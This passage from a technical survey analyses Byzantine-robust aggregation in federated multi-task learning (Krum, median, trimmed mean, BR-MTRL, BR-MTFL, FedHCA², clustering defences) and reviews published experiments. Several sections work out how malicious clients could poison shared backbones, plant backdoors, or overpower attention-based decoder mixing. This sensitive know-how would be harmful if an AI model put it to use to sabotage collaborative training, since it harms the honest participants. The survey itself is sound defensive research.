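An aggregation rule can return a harmful result even when the fraction of malicious clients is below the rule's breakdown point. Suppose three honest clients send −1, 1 and 3, with a mean of 1, and two malicious clients both send −1. The median of the five values is −1, so the backbone moves in the wrong direction. Two in five is below the median's breakdown point, and the malicious values don't stand out because an honest client also sent −1. The median is only guaranteed to fall within the range of the honest values, and that range is wide when honest clients disagree.

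The guarantee for Krum has the same weakness. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that a slight variant of Krum is robust whenever fewer than half the clients are malicious, with the constant

κ = 6 · (1 + f / (n − 2f))

The squared distance between the update Krum selects and the average of the honest updates is at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from their average. With 100 clients, κ is 8 if 20 are malicious, 33 if 45 are, and 153 if 49 are. The bound therefore loosens well before the breakdown point, and also in proportion to how much the honest clients' updates differ.

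Rules that treat each parameter separately are also weaker in large networks, because small shifts in many parameters add up. An attacker that shifts each of ten million parameters by 0.001, which may be well within the honest range, moves the backbone by a Euclidean distance of about 3.2. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of parameters if the honest updates are known only to have bounded variance. More elaborate rules avoid that growth. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) obtains better error rates for the two coordinate-wise rules, but under stronger assumptions about the data.

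The rules can also do harm when nobody attacks. Suppose five honest clients with different tasks each want to raise a different parameter by 1 and leave the other four alone. The plain average and the geometric median both raise every parameter by 0.2. The coordinate-wise median changes nothing, because four of the five values for each parameter are zero. The trimmed mean with β = 0.2 also changes nothing. Krum applies one client's change in full and discards the other four.

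### BR-MTRL

*Byzantine Resilient Federated Multi-Task Representation Learning* (Le and Moothedath, 2025) uses two of these rules in a system with private heads. In each round of its method, BR-MTRL, a randomly selected fifth of the clients train. They follow the same order as in FedRep, making ten passes over their data to train the head and then one to train the backbone. BR-MTRL differs from FedRep in that the server combines the backbones by the geometric median, computed separately for each layer, or by Krum.

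The malicious clients in the experiments trained honestly, but added random Gaussian noise to every parameter of the backbone before sending it.

The network was a version of AlexNet. Its backbone had five convolutional blocks and a linear layer, and its head was one more linear layer. Training lasted 100 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 200 on FEMNIST. All clients classified images but had different classes, so the experiments cover label heterogeneity but not task heterogeneity. The table gives the average accuracy across clients in percent.

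| | CIFAR-10, 100 clients, 2 classes each | CIFAR-10, 100 clients, 5 classes each | CIFAR-10, 1,000 clients, 2 classes each | FEMNIST, 150 clients, 3 classes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Malicious clients* | 20% | 20% | 10% | 33% |
| FedRep, no attack | 87.7 | 80.2 | 80.8 | 76.6 |
| FedRep, attacked | 52.1 | 32.7 | 58.2 | 35.3 |
| FedPer with geometric median, attacked | 72.4 | 50.1 | 63.0 | 52.5 |
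| FedPer with Krum, attacked | 71.9 | 61.2 | 68.2 | 53.1 |
| BR-MTRL with geometric median, attacked | 72.9 | 58.6 | 75.9 | 55.3 |
| BR-MTRL with Krum, attacked | 80.3 | 61.8 | 72.8 | 54.1 |

(The FEMNIST share is uncertain. The text and the results table give 50 malicious clients, but a figure caption gives 20.)

Without a robust rule, the noise made the backbone almost useless. With 100 clients that each had two classes, FedRep under attack scored 52%, while guessing would score 50% if the classes were equally common. On FEMNIST, with three classes per client, FedRep scored 35%, while guessing would score 33%. FedRep scored much lower with five classes per client, but much of that difference would appear even if the attack were equally severe, because guessing among five classes is right only 20% of the time. Le and Moothedath instead interpret the lower score as a sign that the attack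 harms more classes.

The better of the two rules recovered about four fifths of the lost accuracy in the two-class experiments, three fifths with five classes, and just under half on FEMNIST. This leaves BR-MTRL 5 to 21 points below FedRep's accuracy without an attack. The experiments include no run of BR-MTRL without malicious clients, so the cause of the remaining gap is unclear. Some of the noise may still have affected the backbone, or the rules may have discarded useful updates from honest clients.

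The second explanation may account for Krum's weaker result with 1,000 clients. About 200 of them took part in each round, and Krum kept one client's backbone and discarded the other 199 or so. With 100 clients, it discarded 19 per round.

BR-MTRL beat FedPer with the same aggregation rule in all eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 12.9 points. Le and Moothedath attribute this to the order of training, arguing that FedPer is more exposed to malicious clients because it updates the backbone as often as the head. The gain varies so much that its size is hard to predict for a new system. FedAvg, which uses a single model for everyone, did much worse, reaching at most 42% with either rule.

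The average includes the malicious clients' own models, which a measure of spillover should exclude. This probably makes little difference here, because the attackers trained their heads honestly and received the same backbone as everyone else, so their scores should be similar to honest clients' scores.

#### Clients that join later

Le and Moothedath also tested clients that had not taken part in training. These clients receive the finished backbone and train only a head, so unlike the clients in the ColNet experiments, they cannot repair the backbone with their own data. On CIFAR-10, Le and Moothedath held out ten clients and trained the backbone on the other 90, 20 of them malicious. On FEMNIST, they held out ten and trained on 140, ten of them malicious. The held-out clients then trained their heads for ten passes.

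The backbone FedRep trained without an attack transferred well to new clients, but the one it trained under attack did much worse. Both robust rules produced backbones that transferred better than the attacked one. New clients that trained a whole model alone also did poorly, which shows how much new clients depend on the shared backbone. Le and Moothedath plot these results without stating the accuracies. The FEMNIST test was far milder than the main experiment, with 7% of clients malicious instead of 33%.

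#### Noise is easy to reject

Random noise is close to the easiest attack for a distance-based rule to reject. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a million parameters moves a backbone a distance of about 10. The noise vectors of two attackers are nearly orthogonal, so if the honest backbones are close together, two malicious ones are about 14 apart. The attackers are then further from each other than from the honest clients, and Krum gives them the worst scores. Le and Moothedath do not state how strong their noise was.

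This may also have hidden a weakness in how the server selects clients. On FEMNIST, with 50 of 150 clients malicious and 30 selected per round, at least half of the selected clients would be malicious in about 3% of rounds, or five or six rounds in 200. If the server combines only the selected clients' backbones, those rounds are at or past the breakdown point. Attackers that each add their own noise would do little damage in such a round, but attackers that all send the same harmful backbone could control the result.

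BR-MTRL therefore remains untested against attackers that coordinate, reverse their updates or keep them within the range of honest ones, and against backdoors. The backdoor attack PFedBA got past both Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean in FedRep, so there is little reason to expect BR-MTRL to stop it.

### Fault diagnosis in high-speed trains

*BR-MTFL* (You, Yang et al., 2025) introduces a robust aggregation rule designed for federated multi-task learning. Its nine clients represent regional train networks, each diagnosing faults in its trains' motors. The ten possible conditions are a normal motor and three kinds of fault, each at three levels of severity. Each client uses the motor's current to distinguish eight or nine of these conditions. The clients share a backbone and keep their own classifiers, so this is again label heterogeneity.

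The server measures the distance between every pair of backbones and sorts the backbones into two clusters. If a cluster has fewer than three members, the server excludes it and averages the rest. If both clusters have at least three, the server averages all the backbones. You et al. designed this rule to avoid discarding updates when all of them are sound, as Krum and similar rules do.

The average is weighted. After each round, a client compares the accuracy of its own backbone with that of the shared one on its own data, and its weight changes by

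0.01 × (accuracy with own backbone − accuracy with shared backbone)

A client whose data contain something the shared backbone has missed thus gains influence.

Both parts of the rule seem easy to exploit. Suppose seven honest clients send 1 and two malicious ones send 1,000 and 100. The server excludes 1,000, which forms its own cluster, but keeps 100 in the cluster with the honest values. With equal weights, the average is then 13.4, whereas the median of all nine values would be 1. The attackers could make the average as large as they liked by scaling up both numbers, so two clients in nine are enough to break the rule. The weights depend on accuracies that the clients report and the server has no data to check. A client that always claimed 100% for its own backbone and 0% for the shared one would raise its share of the weight from 11% to about 20% in eleven rounds, if the honest clients'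 accuracies did not differ.

You et al. did not test such attacks, because none of their clients was malicious. Their term "Byzantine threats" also covers honest clients whose unusual data pull the shared backbone away from what the others need. The rule worked well against threats of this kind. The table shows accuracy after 11 rounds as they added one component at a time.

| Version | Average of 9 clients | Client 1 | Client 3 |
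|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 81.2% | 34.8% | 100% |
| Shared backbone, everyone included | 86.7% | 88.6% | 81.7% |
| With clustering and exclusion | 99.5% | 98.0% | 100% |
| With adjusted weights as well | 99.7% | 98.8% | 100% |

Unfiltered sharing greatly helped the weakest client but reduced client 3's accuracy by nearly a fifth. Excluding the small cluster eliminated that loss.

In a separate comparison after nine rounds, BR-MTFL averaged 99.3%, against 97.8% for a combination of the median and Krum, 96.9% for Multi-Krum and 85.1% for the trimmed mean. You et al. chose nine rounds because BR-MTFL had converged by then, a choice that favours it over methods that learn more slowly.

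A robustness test disturbed the motor signals by adding noise, masking parts, shifting them in time or flipping them. Accuracy stayed between 95.1% and 96.2%. The algorithm stops once every client reaches a chosen accuracy, here 95%, so the narrow range may reflect the stopping rule more than the effect of the disturbance. Distorted sensor readings are also a much weaker threat than a client that chooses what to send.

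### Stronger attackers

The two benchmarks from 2025 fill part of the gap, although all their clients train a single model without private heads. They show how the aggregation rules handle malicious updates, but give only indirect evidence of what would happen to a backbone with separate heads.

Zhang and colleagues included several attacks that exploit how the rules work. In one, called "A Little Is Enough", the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter and send values slightly to one side of the mean. This is the earlier example with −1, 1 and 3 on a large scale. In another, inner product manipulation, the attackers send a negative multiple of the honest average. Krum and the median only guarantee a result near the honest average, so if that average is close to zero, the result can point the opposite way.

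The next table averages their results over eight attacks on the updates and seven data-poisoning attacks, mostly backdoors. Each figure is also an average over two training algorithms and over clients with similar and dissimilar data. Higher accuracy and lower attack success are better.

| Rule | Accuracy under attacks on updates, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Success of data-poisoning attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
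|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Geometric median | 59.5% | 66.8% | 62.5% | 51.7% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |

The median was the best of the four rules against attacks on the updates. On MNIST, the other three did slightly worse than the plain average under these attacks. Krum was the best against poisoned data, so there is no obvious choice among the four when the type of attack is unknown.

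All the defences were weaker against attacks on the updates when clients differed. With one of the training algorithms on MNIST, the median kept 91.9% accuracy when clients had similar data but only 52.3% when their class proportions differed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for dissimilar clients. Clients with different tasks would probably be even harder to defend, and some newer rules are designed for that situation.

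Random noise was surprisingly the most damaging attack on CIFAR-10 when averaged over all 17 defences. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the defences that detect outliers without robust statistics, and they judge that Krum, the median and the geometric median handle simple noise well. BR-MTRL was therefore tested against an attack that its two aggregation rules are well suited to handle.

Krum also lost the most accuracy as the number of attackers grew. In a separate test with 50 clients on MNIST, its accuracy under attacks on the updates fell by about 35% when the malicious share rose from 10% to 48%. At 48%, 24 clients were malicious, and Krum's guarantee no longer held because it requires more than 50 clients in total to tolerate that many.

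Dao and colleagues tested backdoors in more detail on CIFAR-10. They trained a model without attackers until it converged, then let 10 of the 100 clients attack for 300 rounds. Ten clients took part in each round, so on average one was an attacker. The table gives attack success over the last 30 of those rounds. The last column shows results for a different attack, in which all the malicious clients send greatly enlarged updates in a single round.

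| Rule | Fixed patch | Optimised patch (A3FL) | Trigger from a trained generator (IBA) | Fixed patch, one round, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 98.9% | 100% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Geometric median | 81.0% | 99.4% | 100% | 23.3% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 31.9% | 100% | 75.8% |

The trimmed mean almost entirely stopped the enlarged updates, which were easy to tell from honest ones. Both it and the geometric median did worse than no defence against patient attackers that sent updates of ordinary size. Krum stopped the fixed patch when the attackers were patient but failed when they attacked together, because their enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, as with the two identical updates of 10.

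The robust rules did make some backdoors fade sooner. After the attackers stopped, the fixed-patch backdoor stayed above 50% success for 263 rounds under the plain average, but for only 6 under the median, 20 under the trimmed mean and 70 under the geometric median.

None of the four rules had any effect on IBA. Dao and colleagues found part of the reason: its triggers could fool the model in up to 60% of cases before the attackers had poisoned anything. Aggregation cannot remove a weakness that honest training produces. Attackers can also target the selection rule. In *Bypassing Krum*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) planted backdoors despite Krum.

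Dao and colleagues also trained models from scratch under each rule with no attackers. The plain average reached 74.8% accuracy, the trimmed mean 70.8%, the geometric median 68.9%, Krum 68.2% and the median 54.1%. Because a robust rule runs in every round, honest clients would lose accuracy whether or not anyone attacked. Even the smallest loss, 4 percentage points with the trimmed mean, could cancel the benefit of taking part for clients that gain as little as ColNet's face-attribute classifiers did.

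## Task-specific heads and small task groups

Even when the backbone is aggregated robustly, the system still needs a way to handle the heads. A head can stay with its client, as in FedPer. Clients with the same task can average their heads, or a server can mix the last layers of different tasks, as FedHCA² does with its decoders. An attacker can poison an averaged or mixed head directly, but can reach a head that stays with its client only through the backbone.

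### Heads that never leave the client

A private head trains only on its own client's data, but training adapts it to whatever backbone the client receives. How much this helps depends on the attack. For example, suppose a head multiplies the smile feature s by 2. If a poisoned backbone doubles s, retraining can halve the weight and keep the predictions the same. If the backbone sets s to 0 for every photograph, no weight can recover the feature. If it sets s to 1 only for patched faces, retraining on the client's clean photographs won't correct the head, because the attack doesn't change s in those photographs.

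Private heads can also make robust aggregation easier. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, analyse a system in which each client first fits a linear head to its own data and then sends a gradient for the backbone. The server combines these gradients with a robust rule. With squared error, each example contributes

2 Jᵀ hᵀ (h φ(x) − y)

Here φ(x) is the features, h is the head, y is the correct output, and J measures how the features change with the backbone's parameters. The bracket is the error left after the client fits its head. Once the backbone suits every client, that error is only noise, so all honest clients' gradients are close to zero however much their heads differ.

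The guarantees of rules such as Krum weaken as honest clients' updates differ more from one another. When all clients must share a single model, some of this variation remains even with unlimited data. Toso and colleagues prove that with private heads, the variation shrinks as the backbone improves and clients have more data.

The proof assumes that one backbone can fit all honest clients, and that any small change to the correct backbone would alter those clients' predictions on their own data. The second assumption excludes the hardest case, backdoors, because they rely on changes that clean data do not reveal. Large networks may well violate this assumption.

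Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, tested a backdoor on simulated aircraft engines. Each of four clients trained a network to estimate an engine's remaining life and classify its faults. Some clients' engines had one type of fault and others' had two. The trigger was a pattern of sensor values that hid an approaching failure. The attack succeeded 94.9% of the time under plain averaging, with no statistically significant change in performance on clean data.

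Private heads alone did not protect the honest clients. Combining private heads with Krum on the backbone reduced the attack's success rate to 2.8% but also slightly reduced accuracy. All four clients had the same two tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a backdoor would spread from one task group to another.

### Heads averaged within a task group

If A1, A2 and A3 averaged their heads, A1 could introduce a harmful weight into the other clients' heads, which private heads prevent. In the earlier smile example, clients without patched photographs learn a weight b near 0 on the patch feature. If A1 sends b = 12 and A2 and A3 send 0, the average is 4, and all three models classify a patched, unsmiling face as smiling.

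No published experiment appears to have poisoned group-averaged heads in a federation with several tasks. The closest evidence comes from a single-task experiment. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) had ten clients classify sketches of ten kinds of object. The backbone was frozen, so the clients trained and averaged only the last layer, which held 12,810 parameters (1.3% of the network). The malicious clients altered their training data but otherwise followed the procedure.

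The backdoor worked on 21.9% of triggered sketches with three malicious clients, 31.3% with five and 54.7% with all ten. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.8 percentage points. The frozen backbone probably limited the attack, because a linear head can respond to a trigger only if the trigger changes the backbone's features. Arazzi, Nocera and colleagues exceeded 80% success with triggers designed for a frozen backbone, so the lower figures here are weak evidence that shared heads are safe. An attacker who sent altered weights, like the b = 12 above, might also do better.

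Perifanis and Pavlidis then tried FLTrust, a defence in which the server computes its own update from trusted data it holds. The server gives more weight to client updates that point the same way as its own and rescales them to the same length. With 1,000 trusted sketches, the backdoor's success fell to 1.8% with three malicious clients and 4.0% with five. Rules that rely on an honest majority can't handle five malicious clients out of ten. In a multi-task federation, however, the server would need trusted, labelled data for every task, since an update to a landmark head can't be compared with one to an attribute head.

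### Decoders mixed across tasks

In FedHCA², only the small prediction heads stay private. Lu and colleagues combine the decoders layer by layer, using a form of attention. Let Δᵢ be the latest change in one layer of decoder i, and d the number of parameters in that layer. The server proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the inner product of Δᵢ with the change in every decoder, including decoder i itself, and divides each result by √d.
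2. It turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1: wᵢⱼ = exp(Δᵢ · Δⱼ / √d) / Σₖ exp(Δᵢ · Δₖ / √d).
3. It computes the merged update Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Δⱼ.
4. It adds to decoder i that decoder's own change plus the merged update multiplied by β, a number the server learns separately for each layer.

A decoder that detects edges can thus take in changes from one that estimates depth. This helps tasks learn from each other, but it also lets a malicious client directly influence the task-specific layers of other groups.

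The weights favour decoders that changed in a similar direction, but an inner product also grows with the length of the vectors. For example, suppose a layer has four parameters and two honest decoders both change by (1, 0, 0, 0). The table shows what each honest decoder receives, before multiplication by β, when a third decoder is malicious.

| Malicious decoder sends | Its weight | Merged update |
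|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 33% | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| (−6, 0, 0, 0) | 1.5% | (0.90, 0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 6, 0, 0) | 23% | (0.77, 1.40, 0, 0) |
| (6, 6, 0, 0) | 86% | (5.29, 5.15, 0, 0) |

The rule gives almost no weight to a reversed update, but it gives most of the weight to an attacker that enlarges the honest change and adds a harmful one. To do this, the attacker must guess which way the honest decoders are moving, which is easier for a client with the same task.

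In a real layer, the attention may have little effect. If 10,000 parameters each change by 0.001, the inner product of two identical changes is 0.01, and dividing by √d = 100 gives 0.0001. All decoders then get nearly equal weights, and the result is close to a plain average, which does not limit the length of an update.

Another weakness is that a client with several tasks sends several decoders. In one arrangement that Lu and colleagues tested, four clients had one task each and a fifth had five, so the fifth client supplied five of the nine decoders. If that client had been malicious, attackers would have made up 20% of the clients but supplied 56% of the decoders.

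The learned factor β offers some protection because it adjusts in the same way as the encoder's weight. But the published formula sets no lower limit on β, so if honest training undoes a very large malicious update, β could fall far below zero. The server would then apply later updates in reverse, unless the software prevents this.

These possibilities follow from the formulas, but Lu and colleagues included no attackers in their experiments, and nobody appears to have published a test with a malicious decoder. Keeping the decoders private would close this path and might reduce performance only slightly. In Lu and colleagues' main arrangement, combining only the encoders improved average performance per task by 1.89% over training alone, and combining the decoders as well raised this to 2.18%, a difference of 0.29 percentage points.

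### Attackers concentrated in one group

A majority defence needs an honest majority among the updates it combines, not just in the whole federation. If 60 clients are split into six task groups of ten, 12 attackers are 20% of the federation, but six of them in the same group are 60% of that group. The median and trimmed mean can then return whatever the attackers want for that group's head, and 12 attackers are enough to control two groups this way.

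This can happen even by chance. If the 12 attackers are spread at random, there is about a 12% probability that attackers make up at least half of at least one group. If the groups never change, such a group stays compromised throughout training.

Krum reaches its limit sooner. Its usual guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 clients for f attackers, which gives these limits:

| Clients whose updates Krum combines | Attackers it can tolerate |
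|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 60 | 28 |

A group of three cannot meet the condition even for one attacker. With n = 3 and f = 1, Krum compares each update with n − f − 2 = 0 neighbours. All three updates therefore get the same score, which makes the selection arbitrary. The median tolerates one attacker in three, but A1 could set it to any value between those of A2 and A3.

Krum can appear to work outside its guarantee. In the engine experiments, Mitra and colleagues used it with f = 1 and only four clients, one fewer than it requires. When two of the four colluded, Krum was the only rule that withstood the attack, while the median and trimmed mean failed completely. With these settings, Krum would have selected a malicious update if the two attackers had sent identical ones, as in the earlier example with five clients. Its success must therefore have depended on how the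 attackers colluded.

The backbone doesn't have to share this weakness. A server can combine the backbones of all 60 clients at once, as Le and Moothedath did for all selected clients, and apply separate rules only to the heads. However, honest backbones from different tasks differ more, which loosens the guarantee in another way. When tasks have different outputs, the server must still combine heads within each group, because only clients in the same group have heads of the same shape.

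### Can clustering isolate attackers?

Most of the evidence on malicious clients in groups comes from clustered federated learning, where clients with similar data form clusters and each cluster trains its own model, usually including the last layers. The clients generally do the same kind of task, so the results apply only indirectly to task groups.

Some defences use clustering. *MUDGUARD* (2022) clusters updates by direction and size, averages each cluster separately, and returns each average to the clients in that cluster. If all malicious updates are in separate clusters from honest ones, they can't harm honest clients, even when attackers are the majority. Alharbi's *Robust Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Malicious Attacks* (2025) also groups similar models to filter out malicious ones, and reports better results than existing defences when clients' data differ strongly.

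This kind of isolation depends on malicious updates differing from honest ones. A backdoor attacker whose updates resemble those of honest clients may be clustered with them. Lai and colleagues found that backdoors worked best on honest clients whose data resembled the attackers', so clustering would then group the attacker with the clients it can harm most.

In some designs, an attacker can choose its group. *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (Tao, Yang and Kulkarni, 2023) studies a system in which the server sends every client all the clusters' models. An honest client picks the model with the lowest error on its own data, then returns a gradient and the name of its chosen cluster. A malicious client can name any cluster and send any gradient. The server takes the median or trimmed mean of the gradients within each cluster.

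Their proof allows for the worst case, in which all the attackers join the smallest cluster. For the trimmed mean, it requires approximately

4α / p ≤ β < 1/2

where α is the malicious share of all clients, p is the share of honest clients that belong in the smallest cluster, and β is the share of values trimmed at each end. With 60 clients in six equal groups, this guarantee covers only one attacker. Part of the reason is that the proof is cautious, counting on only a quarter of a cluster's honest clients to choose the right cluster. In practice the rule could probably tolerate more. Still, if all 12 attackers joined a group with eight honest clients, they would be 60% of it.

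Tao and colleagues did not test this worst case, in which attackers concentrate in one cluster. In their experiments on simulated regression problems, the 5% of clients that were malicious chose clusters by the same error test as honest clients. Each cluster had about 40 clients, so an even spread would put two attackers in each. The robust versions generally did better than plain averaging within clusters, which shows that the rules help against scattered attackers.

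Attackers can also disrupt the clustering. *Practical Poisoning Attacks with Limited Byzantine Clients in Clustered Federated Learning* (Vo, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that first cause the system to group clients whose data differ, then amplify the mismatch between each client's best model and its group's average. The attackers need no knowledge of the honest clients or the defence. In the worst results, the attacks harmed 54% of clients and lowered accuracy by up to 48%. When only 0.1% of clients were malicious, the attacks still harmed about 4%. The defences FLTrust and FLAME did not stop the attacks, which harmed up to 38% of clients in one of the two clustering systems tested.

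These attacks spread harm by mixing up groups rather than by getting into one chosen group. ColNet may still be vulnerable to similar manipulation, because its October 2025 version forms groups from the backbones that clients send. Fixed groups would prevent this, but only if someone can verify each client's actual task.

A defence inside each cluster can catch some of the attackers that get in. *EBS-CFL* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) discards negatively correlated gradients and takes a weighted combination of the rest, without exposing any single client's gradient. A reversed update should fail this test, but a malicious update that mostly agrees with the honest ones, such as the decoder update (6, 6, 0, 0), would pass.

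Checking a member's average error can also miss an attack. *Defending Against Diverse Attacks in Federated Learning Through Consensus-Based Bi-Level Optimization* (2024) describes a cluster of three clients in which one relabels a single class and has more data than the others. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the honest peer's model has a loss of 0.5 on each. The attacker's model could have a loss of 0.3 on nine classes and 2.3 on the relabelled one. Both averages are 0.5, so the third client would give the two models equal weight.

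### Harming a task whose head the attacker never sees

An attacker can make a head fail without having access to it or knowing its task. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues, 2024) showed this in a non-federated setting, on models in which several heads share one backbone. The attack makes small changes to the input when the model is in use, rather than changing its parameters during training.

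The attacker has the backbone, some labelled data for the visible tasks, and at least the ability to query their heads. It has neither the hidden task's head nor its labels. The attack exploits catastrophic forgetting, the loss of one ability when a network trains only on others:

1. The attacker copies the backbone B and trains the copy on the visible tasks alone, with their heads fixed. The new backbone, B′, loses some of the features that the hidden task needs.
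2. For a given image x, the attacker looks for a small change δ that makes the original backbone produce the features of the forgetful one, so that B(x + δ) is close to B′(x).
3. A stronger version exaggerates the difference between the two sets of features, and adds a penalty for errors on the visible tasks.

Zhe and colleagues tested the attack on face attributes from CelebA, hiding one attribute at a time. The attack could change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The table gives accuracy on the hidden attribute when the attacker had full access to the visible heads.

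| Hidden attribute | No attack | Basic attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 97.7% | 89.2% | 37.4% |
| Wavy hair | 81.2% | 69.3% | 23.7% |
| Wearing lipstick | 93.0% | 88.3% | 38.6% |
| Smiling | 92.1% | 49.2% | 30.6% |
| Black hair | 88.2% | 89.0% | 41.7% |

The basic attack worked well only on smiling, an attribute that the copied backbone forgot easily. The stronger attack reduced accuracy on every hidden attribute to below 50%, worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Accuracy on the visible attributes stayed above 99%, higher than without an attack, partly because the penalty steered the images towards the correct answers on those tasks. When the attacker could query only the visible heads, accuracy on the hidden attribute was still only 23% to 57%.

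A client in a federation already has the backbone, its own head and its own labelled data, which are most of what this attack needs. Keeping B1's landmark head secret would therefore not stop A1 from attempting the attack. But A1 would also have to alter the photographs that B1's model receives, and taking part in training does not let it do that. The hidden tasks were all classification tasks, so the effect on landmarks is unknown. Robust aggregation does not defend against this attack, because the attack works on an honestly trained backbone.

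The first step of the attack could also be adapted to poison training. A malicious client could train its backbone to forget other tasks' features and send an enlarged version of that change. Its model would still perform its own task, so accuracy on that task would not reveal the attack. Zhe and colleagues did not send B′ to anyone, and it remains untested whether the change would persist after averaging with updates from honest clients that still train the other tasks.

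## Telling an unusual task from an attacker

Robust aggregation rules give less weight to updates that are far from the majority, but an honest client with a rare task may send updates as far away as an attacker's.

Suppose ten honest clients share a backbone with one parameter. Six of them need to raise it and send +1, while the other four have a different task and send −1. The plain average is 0.2. The median is 1, the same as it would be without the four clients, and Krum also returns 1. If the clients keep sending these updates, every round moves the backbone further from what the four need. The median ignores these four honest clients because they are outnumbered, and it would ignore four attackers for the same reason.

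### Why no rule can always tell them apart

Now suppose that eight clients send 0 and two send 1, and that the server knows two of the ten are malicious. If the attackers sent the 1s, the honest mean is 0. But the attackers could also be two of the clients that sent 0, which would leave six honest 0s and two honest 1s, with a mean of 0.25.

The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer in both. The best answer is 0.125, which is off by 0.125 in each case, because any other answer is further off in one of them.

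The server could rule out the second case if it knew from some outside source that honest updates never differ by more than 0.5. Collecting more data from each client would not help, because the numbers in this example contain no sampling error. Guarantees for robust rules therefore depend on an assumption about how much honest clients differ.

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, cite a general lower bound from earlier work. Let δ be the malicious share of clients, and let G be the greatest distance allowed between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean. At a perfect solution, the average honest gradient would be zero. No algorithm can guarantee that training ends with the squared length of this gradient below

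δG² / 4

Doubling the malicious share doubles this minimum error, and doubling the distance between honest gradients quadruples it. If all honest clients have the same gradient, the minimum is zero.

Private heads could lower this minimum for the backbone, since Toso and colleagues proved that such heads can make honest clients' gradients more alike. But they cannot remove the difference between those gradients if the tasks need conflicting features.

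### Learning from contaminated tasks

*Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (Tian, Li and Avella Medina, 2026) works out how accurate any method can be when some tasks are malicious and the honest ones differ. It considers K tasks with n examples each, and every model has d parameters. An attacker may look at the honest data before choosing up to a share ε of the tasks, where ε is less than half, and replacing their data with anything.

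The method has to estimate a shared centre, which is the model with the lowest average error over all the tasks as they were before the attack. It also has to estimate the best model for each honest task. Let h be the typical distance between a task's gradient and the average gradient, and hₖ the limit on that distance for task k. Apart from constant factors, the worst-case error for the shared centre is at least

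√(d / nK) + √ε · h + ε / √n

For the honest tasks' own models, it is at least the smaller of two quantities:

√(d / nK) + √ε · h + hₖ + ε / √n  and  √(d / n)

The term √ε · h comes from the same ambiguity as the example with zeros and ones. Suppose the correct parameter is 1 for a tenth of the tasks and 0 for the rest, so the centre is 0.1. An attacker can replace the data of the unusual tasks with ordinary data, so that all the tasks look alike and the centre appears to be 0. The error is 0.1, which is about √ε · h, because ε is 0.1 and h is 0.3 here.

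The next table gives the size of each term for 50 tasks with 1,000 examples each, 100 parameters, a malicious share of 10% and h = 0.2.

| Source of error | Term | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Limited data, with all tasks pooled | √(d / nK) | 0.045 |
| Attackers exploiting differences between tasks | √ε · h | 0.063 |
| Attackers when all honest tasks are identical | ε / √n | 0.003 |
| Limited data, with one task training alone | √(d / n) | 0.316 |

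The first three terms add up to 0.11. A task with hₖ = 0.1 can therefore reach an error of about 0.21 by sharing, compared with 0.32 alone. For a task with hₖ = 0.5, sharing would give an error of 0.61, so the task does better using only its own data. A good method only has to let such a task fall back on its own data, without working out whether the task is honest. The task then has the same error as it would without a federation.

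#### Methods that fall short

Tian and colleagues then showed that several popular approaches cannot reach this limit, even when the task is simply to estimate the mean of normally distributed data:

- Methods that pull each task's model towards a shared centre can have an error of order ε√(d/n) instead of ε/√n. With 100 parameters, this term is ten times as large.
- Methods that give each task a suspicion score from its own data and drop the highest scorers can have the same excess error.
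- Methods that penalise the size of all the models' parameters together, or split each model into two penalised parts, can do as badly as training alone even without an attacker.

Because the median and the geometric median are closely related to the first approach, Tian and colleagues expect them to have the same weakness.

The excess error arises because random noise alone puts an honest task's estimate about √(d/n) away from the truth. An attacker can submit estimates that far off, and none will look unusual. Honest errors point in random directions and largely cancel in the average, but the attacker can make all of its errors point the same way. If the attacker controls a share ε of the tasks, this shifts the average by ε√(d/n).

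The coordinated errors are visible only when the server looks at the tasks together. In the example with 100 parameters and 10% malicious tasks, they would make the variance in the attacker's chosen direction about ten times its normal value. The algorithm that Tian and colleagues propose looks for such directions. In each round of training, it works as follows:

1. Every task computes its gradient at the current model.
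2. The server estimates how much the gradients should vary, using the spread of the data within each task. It leaves out tasks whose estimates disagree with most of the others.
3. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most beyond this expected amount.
4. If the excess is above a threshold, it removes one task at random from among those that deviate most in that direction. Larger deviations make removal more likely. It then returns to step 3.
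5. Otherwise, it averages the remaining gradients and uses the result to update the shared centre.

Each task also trains its own model. If its gradient is within a distance λ of the robust average, it uses the average. If not, it uses its own gradient moved by λ towards the average. With λ = 1, a gradient at distance 3 from the average moves to distance 2. An honest task that the server removed in step 4 can therefore still train a model that suits it.

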